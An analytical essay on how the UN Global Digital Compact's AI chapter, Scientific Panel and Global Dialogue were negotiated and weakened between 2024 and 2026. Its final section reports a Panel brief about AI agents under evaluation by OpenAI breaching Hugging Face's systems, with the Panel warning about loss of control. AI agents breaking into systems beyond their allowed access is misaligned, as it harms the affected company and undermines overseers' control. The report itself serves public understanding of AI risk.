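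*World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the UN's record of the 22 September meeting, reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, told the Assembly it had nothing of substance to adopt because the text lacked consensus. He said that Russia had asked for more talks and others had refused. He called this a defeat for the sovereign equality of states and said that Western governments were hiding behind the developing countries they claimed to help. According to TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*, he also asked the Assembly's President to postpone the decision until states had agreed on the text.

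The Republic of the Congo, responding for the African Group, said the amendment would not help the Assembly meet the continent's expectations and proposed a no-action motion, which stops the Assembly from voting on a proposal. (DW's *UN reform plan adopted despite Russian opposition* (2024) wrongly attributes the motion to the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo.) Mexico seconded the motion and objected that Russia's amendment "was never raised during negotiations", which left delegations no time to consider it. Mexico had wanted amendments of its own but did not propose them. Cameroon also supported the motion.

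Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre" that reflected Western arrogance, and said Western governments had failed to negotiate in good faith for 18 months. Belarus asked the Assembly to consider the substance of the amendment. Their procedural complaint had some merit, since a no-action motion is designed to avoid that discussion. But Mexico's objection was at least as strong. Russia had made its unhappiness clear by breaking silence on earlier drafts, but it gave other states two days to consider this wording. The motion also came from the African Group, which weakened Venezuela's charge against the West.

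The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it, but Venezuela did not, despite its speech. Another 28 states did not take part, according to *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action* (Ultes, 2024).

Some reports, such as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), describe this as a vote on the amendment, with 143 countries against and seven in favour. According to the UN record, the Assembly never voted on the amendment. Many of the 143 presumably support non-interference, which is already in the Charter, but did not want to reopen the Pact that morning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many governments think states should come first in digital policy.

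### What Russia's distancing meant

The Assembly then adopted the Pact, with the Compact annexed, without a vote. Vershinin said that Russia was "distancing itself from the consensus" on both documents. A state that does this lets a text pass but records that it does not share the commitment. The Compact was still a consensus text for UN purposes. Because the Compact is non-binding, the statement did not release Russia from any legal duty, but if other governments later cite one of the Compact's commitments, Russia can reply that it never agreed.

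TASS reported two grounds for Russia's objections, disarmament and the participation of non-governmental organisations in the work of the UN human rights office. Neither concerned AI. The United Nations text limits the Compact to "the non-military domain", so the disarmament objection must have been to the Pact. The other objection is more relevant to the Compact, which deals with human rights online, and it fits Russia's wish to keep decisions among governments. Vershinin said these grounds "especially" mattered, so Russia may have had others.

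Civil society has since had a place in the UN's AI meetings, on terms that states settled in 2025. On 7 July 2026, Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026) during the governmental segment of the first Global Dialogue. APC had signed both the 2023 letter to Eneström and Gatete and the 2024 brief. The keynote gave APC a much bigger role than a two-minute statement in an online session would have, but it did not give APC a vote.

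States are due to review the Compact in 2027, and who takes part may again depend on an early procedural choice. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026), who works on digital policy at the UN University, warned that states might fix the review's scope before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January. Schoemaker was most concerned about countries that may never get a fair chance to build the technology themselves. These countries have a vote in the General Assembly but could still find that others have already decided what the review will cover.

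## Whether the AI text was too weak

Even a non-binding text can set tasks and dates specific enough for outsiders to notice when governments miss them. By that test, the AI chapter weakened between April and September 2024. Most of what it lost concerned the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and governments restored part of it in 2025.

### How the Panel and the Dialogue changed

| Text | The Panel's reports | The Panel's other tasks | The Dialogue |
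|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft (April 2024) | Every six months | Early warning; common assessment methods and definitions | Annual; outside experts and government AI safety institutes |
| Rev.1 (May) | No interval | Common methods and definitions; measures to reduce risks | Annual "contact group" of government officials |
| Rev.2 (June) | Annual | Identifying gaps in knowledge | Annual; member states, informed by the Panel's reports |
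| Rev.3 (July) | Not mentioned | None beyond its assessments | No interval; governments and stakeholders; the Panel "could" inform it |
| Adopted text (September) | Not mentioned | None beyond its assessments | No interval; governments and stakeholders; no mention of the Panel |
| Terms of reference (August 2025) | Annual, plus thematic briefs | Updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year | Annual; governments and stakeholders; the Panel presents its report |

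Under the United Nations zero draft, the Panel would have watched for new developments and given early warning "as necessary". It would also have supported common methods for assessing AI. Governments cannot easily compare their results if they test the same model in different ways.

Eneström and Milambo removed the early warning and the six-month interval in Rev.1, only six weeks later. Few people seem to have noticed. Digital Watch's list of the main changes, *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, mentions only that the Panel would now cover other emerging technologies too. The common methods lasted until Rev.2, which also replaced a commitment to promote "scientific consensus" on AI with one to promote "scientific understanding".

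The change from consensus to understanding lowered the Panel's ambition, since governments would find it harder to ignore a position that scientists from every region had agreed on. But the change also had an advantage, because researchers disagree about how dangerous AI may become, and a panel required to reach consensus might leave out the questions on which its members differ most.

The Dialogue changed even more. In the zero draft, it would have brought civil society, companies and academics together with AI safety institutes, the public bodies that some governments have set up to test advanced models. The participants would have promoted safety standards developed through the AI Safety Summits, a separate series of international meetings. Rev.1 replaced this with an International Contact Group on AI Governance, made up of the officials responsible for AI safety in each government. Other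 groups would only have supported its work from outside.

Whether the contact group was a weaker proposal depends on what the critic wanted. It was worse for anyone who wanted to take part in the discussions. But it would have brought the officials who deal with AI safety together every year to discuss safety specifically, and the Dialogue that states finally adopted has no such focus. Rev.3 of the United Nations text also dropped a promise to support interoperable "safety standards as well as risk management". States instead promised to share best practices and promote "common understanding".

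The AI chapter improved in some respects during the negotiations. Rev.1 added "effective human oversight" to the Compact's general principles, and Rev.2 added an undertaking to promote it to the AI chapter. In the final United Nations text, the principle covers a technology's whole life cycle, from before design to retirement. "Promote" is a weak verb, and nobody has to report on their efforts, but the undertaking survived both rounds of objections. The Panel also gained balanced geographic representation, which made it easier for developing countries to trust.

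### What the critics wanted

Civil society groups had good evidence that the human rights wording had softened. In the zero draft, states would have asked Guterres to propose a UN advisory service on human rights and digital technology. In Rev.1, they would have supported his call for one. By Rev.2, as Digital Watch pointed out at the time, they would only have taken note of the UN human rights office's existing work. In the adopted text, states acknowledge an advisory service but leave it dependent on voluntary funding.

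Negotiators also weakened the wording on AI ethics. An early draft would have committed states to "adhere to" UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, but the final text commits them only to take it into account.

Some rights language became firmer in Rev.2, which added promises to set up effective oversight and remedies for rights abuses and not to restrict the flow of information in ways that break international law. Both promises are in the final text. Critics who feared state control could count them as gains, and some civil society groups feared control at least as much as a weak text. Manushya Foundation's *Global Digital Compact (GDC)'s recipe for digital disaster* (2024) accused the drafters of censorship and centralisation and warned that the internet could become "a playground for powerful interests".

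Industry was not asking for a stronger AI chapter. The trade association CCIA welcomed the direction of the August draft, and CIRA and its co-signatories complained of too many new UN initiatives.

A separate argument concerns severe risks, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer control. The adopted AI chapter doesn't mention such a system. It doesn't require developers to run safety tests, and it gives no institution the power to inspect a model or delay its release. Elsewhere in the Compact, states call on technology companies to assess their impact on human rights and build safeguards into the training of AI models, but companies are free to ignore the call. The Compact doesn't cover military AI, where mistakes could be especially dangerous.

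These omissions are serious, but they did not result from concessions by Eneström and Milambo. The zero draft had no inspections or mandatory tests either, and it already limited its safety standards to non-military AI. Stronger duties would probably have failed anyway, since the United States was resisting even a panel and a discussion forum. Early warning, however, was dropped from the text even though it would have required nothing of companies.

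### What the co-facilitators thought they had lost

At the Carnegie Council event where Eneström defended the process, Francesco Lapenta, an academic at John Cabot University, said that "fundamental" language had disappeared between drafts and asked the ambassadors which missing element they most regretted.

Milambo conceded that the level of ambition "did come down a bit" and cited as an example a dashboard on which anyone could have followed progress towards the Compact's targets. This was probably the online portal in the zero draft, where governments and others would have reported each year on what they had done. If so, it disappeared in Rev.1, along with the early warning. Milambo added that the co-facilitators had saved the follow-up report and the high-level review.

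Eneström first said they had lost nothing except what Milambo had named. She then added that they had wanted "really concrete commitments" that people could measure, and had given up some of them. She was proud that they had kept the ambition, although they had initially wanted a more ambitious document.

Her second point fits the drafts better than her first. The zero draft set a goal of basic digital skills for 80 per cent of people, while the adopted text aims for "as many as possible". The target for broadband prices changed from less than 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent to "accessible to the widest section of the population". The adopted text kept a few figures, including a 50 per cent increase in the data available for tracking the UN's development goals. It also kept the review that Milambo mentioned, but moved the first one from the session that began in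 2025 to the one that begins in 2027.

Neither ambassador mentioned what the Panel had lost, though Eneström had said earlier in the discussion that there "has to be a link" between the Panel's discussions and governments' policy decisions. She was right that a link was needed, but governments had just deleted the only sentence in the AI chapter that connected the Panel to the Dialogue. She may have been looking ahead, since she also said the General Assembly still had to decide how the Panel would work.

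Eneström's claim to have kept the ambition is strongest for the two bodies themselves, which survived American resistance and two broken silence procedures. It is weaker for their duties, which the drafters cut until almost everything depended on the next negotiation. Vilas Dhar, a member of Guterres's advisory body on AI, told Lapenta that people should ask what governments had left out and why.

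### The argument over the terms of reference

The next co-facilitators, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, held their first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Developing countries wanted much more than the Compact had promised. In March the G77 asked for annual reports and quarterly digests from the Panel, a more frequent schedule than the zero draft's six-monthly reports. It also wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations or shared governance frameworks.

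But the group wanted governments to run the Panel. Government representatives would have formed its plenary and elected its leadership, with independent scientists in working groups under the plenary. This was close to the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments review draft reports and approve the summaries.

Tony Oweke, who had represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence over the Panel. He describes the developing countries' request as a "tenuous link" between governments and the Panel. The March statement asked for far more, so either the group had softened its position by the summer or its position looked more moderate in hindsight.

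In May the co-facilitators tried a compromise. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, describes an appointment committee of 20 people, half drawn from government nominations and half chosen by the Secretary-General. The next draft gave states more control over appointments. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it a "clear regression". The human rights organisation also wanted formal links to the UN's human rights bodies, and worried that excluding military AI would also exclude systems with both civilian and military uses.

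The G77 would not support that draft either, but for nearly opposite reasons. It wanted a "clear outcome" from the Dialogue and a leading role for governments, while Global Partners Digital wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated. Both could fairly call the draft weak, but if the co-facilitators had strengthened it for one, they would have made it worse for the other.

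On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out a fourth revision under a silence procedure that ended at 1 p.m. the next day. The revision provided for intergovernmental negotiations on a further text about AI governance, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted a more modest version without a vote on 26 August. Under it, the chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into the 2027 review of the Compact.

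### What the 2025 resolution restored

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the Panel 40 members with three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, so governments have a say in who serves but hold no seats. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

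States restored the annual report and the annual Dialogue, and told the Panel to present the report at the Dialogue. The Panel's chairs also answer to the General Assembly in a public discussion up to twice a year. Eneström therefore got most of the link she had asked for. But the report must be "non-prescriptive", meaning the Panel can explain what a policy might do but can't tell governments to adopt it. States did not restore the common assessment methods or the role for AI safety institutes. They also provided no new budget, so the two bodies must rely on existing UN staff and voluntary donations.

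The G77 joined the consensus but warned that others should not mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its priorities. Among outside commentators, Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praised a "timely and substantive step". Fathi (2025), in *AI moves fast, diplomacy crawls*, saw "ambition without teeth", arguing that the new bodies would produce reports and discussions while avoiding the hardest questions.

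Oweke's more specific criticism is that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so they passed a "vague" resolution that did not say how the Panel should adopt its working methods. The Panel's schedule also gives reviewers less time to find mistakes. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each round of assessments, while the AI Panel has one year, and its thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its reports. The zero draft's six-monthly reports would have made this problem worse, so a longer interval was sensible, even if dropping the interval altogether was not.

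### The Panel's first year

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it demanded a vote when the Assembly met to appoint the Panel on 12 February 2026. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank.

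The Panel has no power to regulate anything, so the American argument is odd as a description of it. The argument makes more sense as a worry that governments could later use the Panel's findings to justify rules. The European Union, Australia and Canada, which had reportedly objected to Rev.3 in 2024, welcomed the appointments. The weaker text may have helped get the Compact adopted, but it did not secure lasting American support. The US administration changed in January 2025, so a stronger text might not have secured it either.

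The Panel, co-chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", which is more direct than anything in the Compact's AI chapter.

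In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the report's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train the systems, and that governments relying on it might overlook those people's responsibility. Salvaggio acknowledged that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, but thought the definition undermined this. In June, Oweke had raised the related concern that four of the Panel's members worked mainly for large American technology companies.

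At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the Panel presented its findings and participants discussed them. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, IISD reported. The Compact says little about the first two. But under the resolution, the meeting's only formal product is a summary by its chairs. Governments did not have to respond to the Panel's warnings or act on them, so the G77 still did not have the "clear outcome" it had wanted.

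In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to providing early warning when it announced, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

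This partly supports Eneström. The Panel issued a warning within months of an incident, although governments had removed the duty to do so from the Compact two years earlier. The 2025 resolution lets the Panel publish briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, but doesn't require it to, so future members may publish fewer. The General Assembly may also decide in the 2027 review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Before then, governments will meet at the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Its chairs are to seek "common understandings", which would be the first text on AI governance that states have agreed through the Dialogue.
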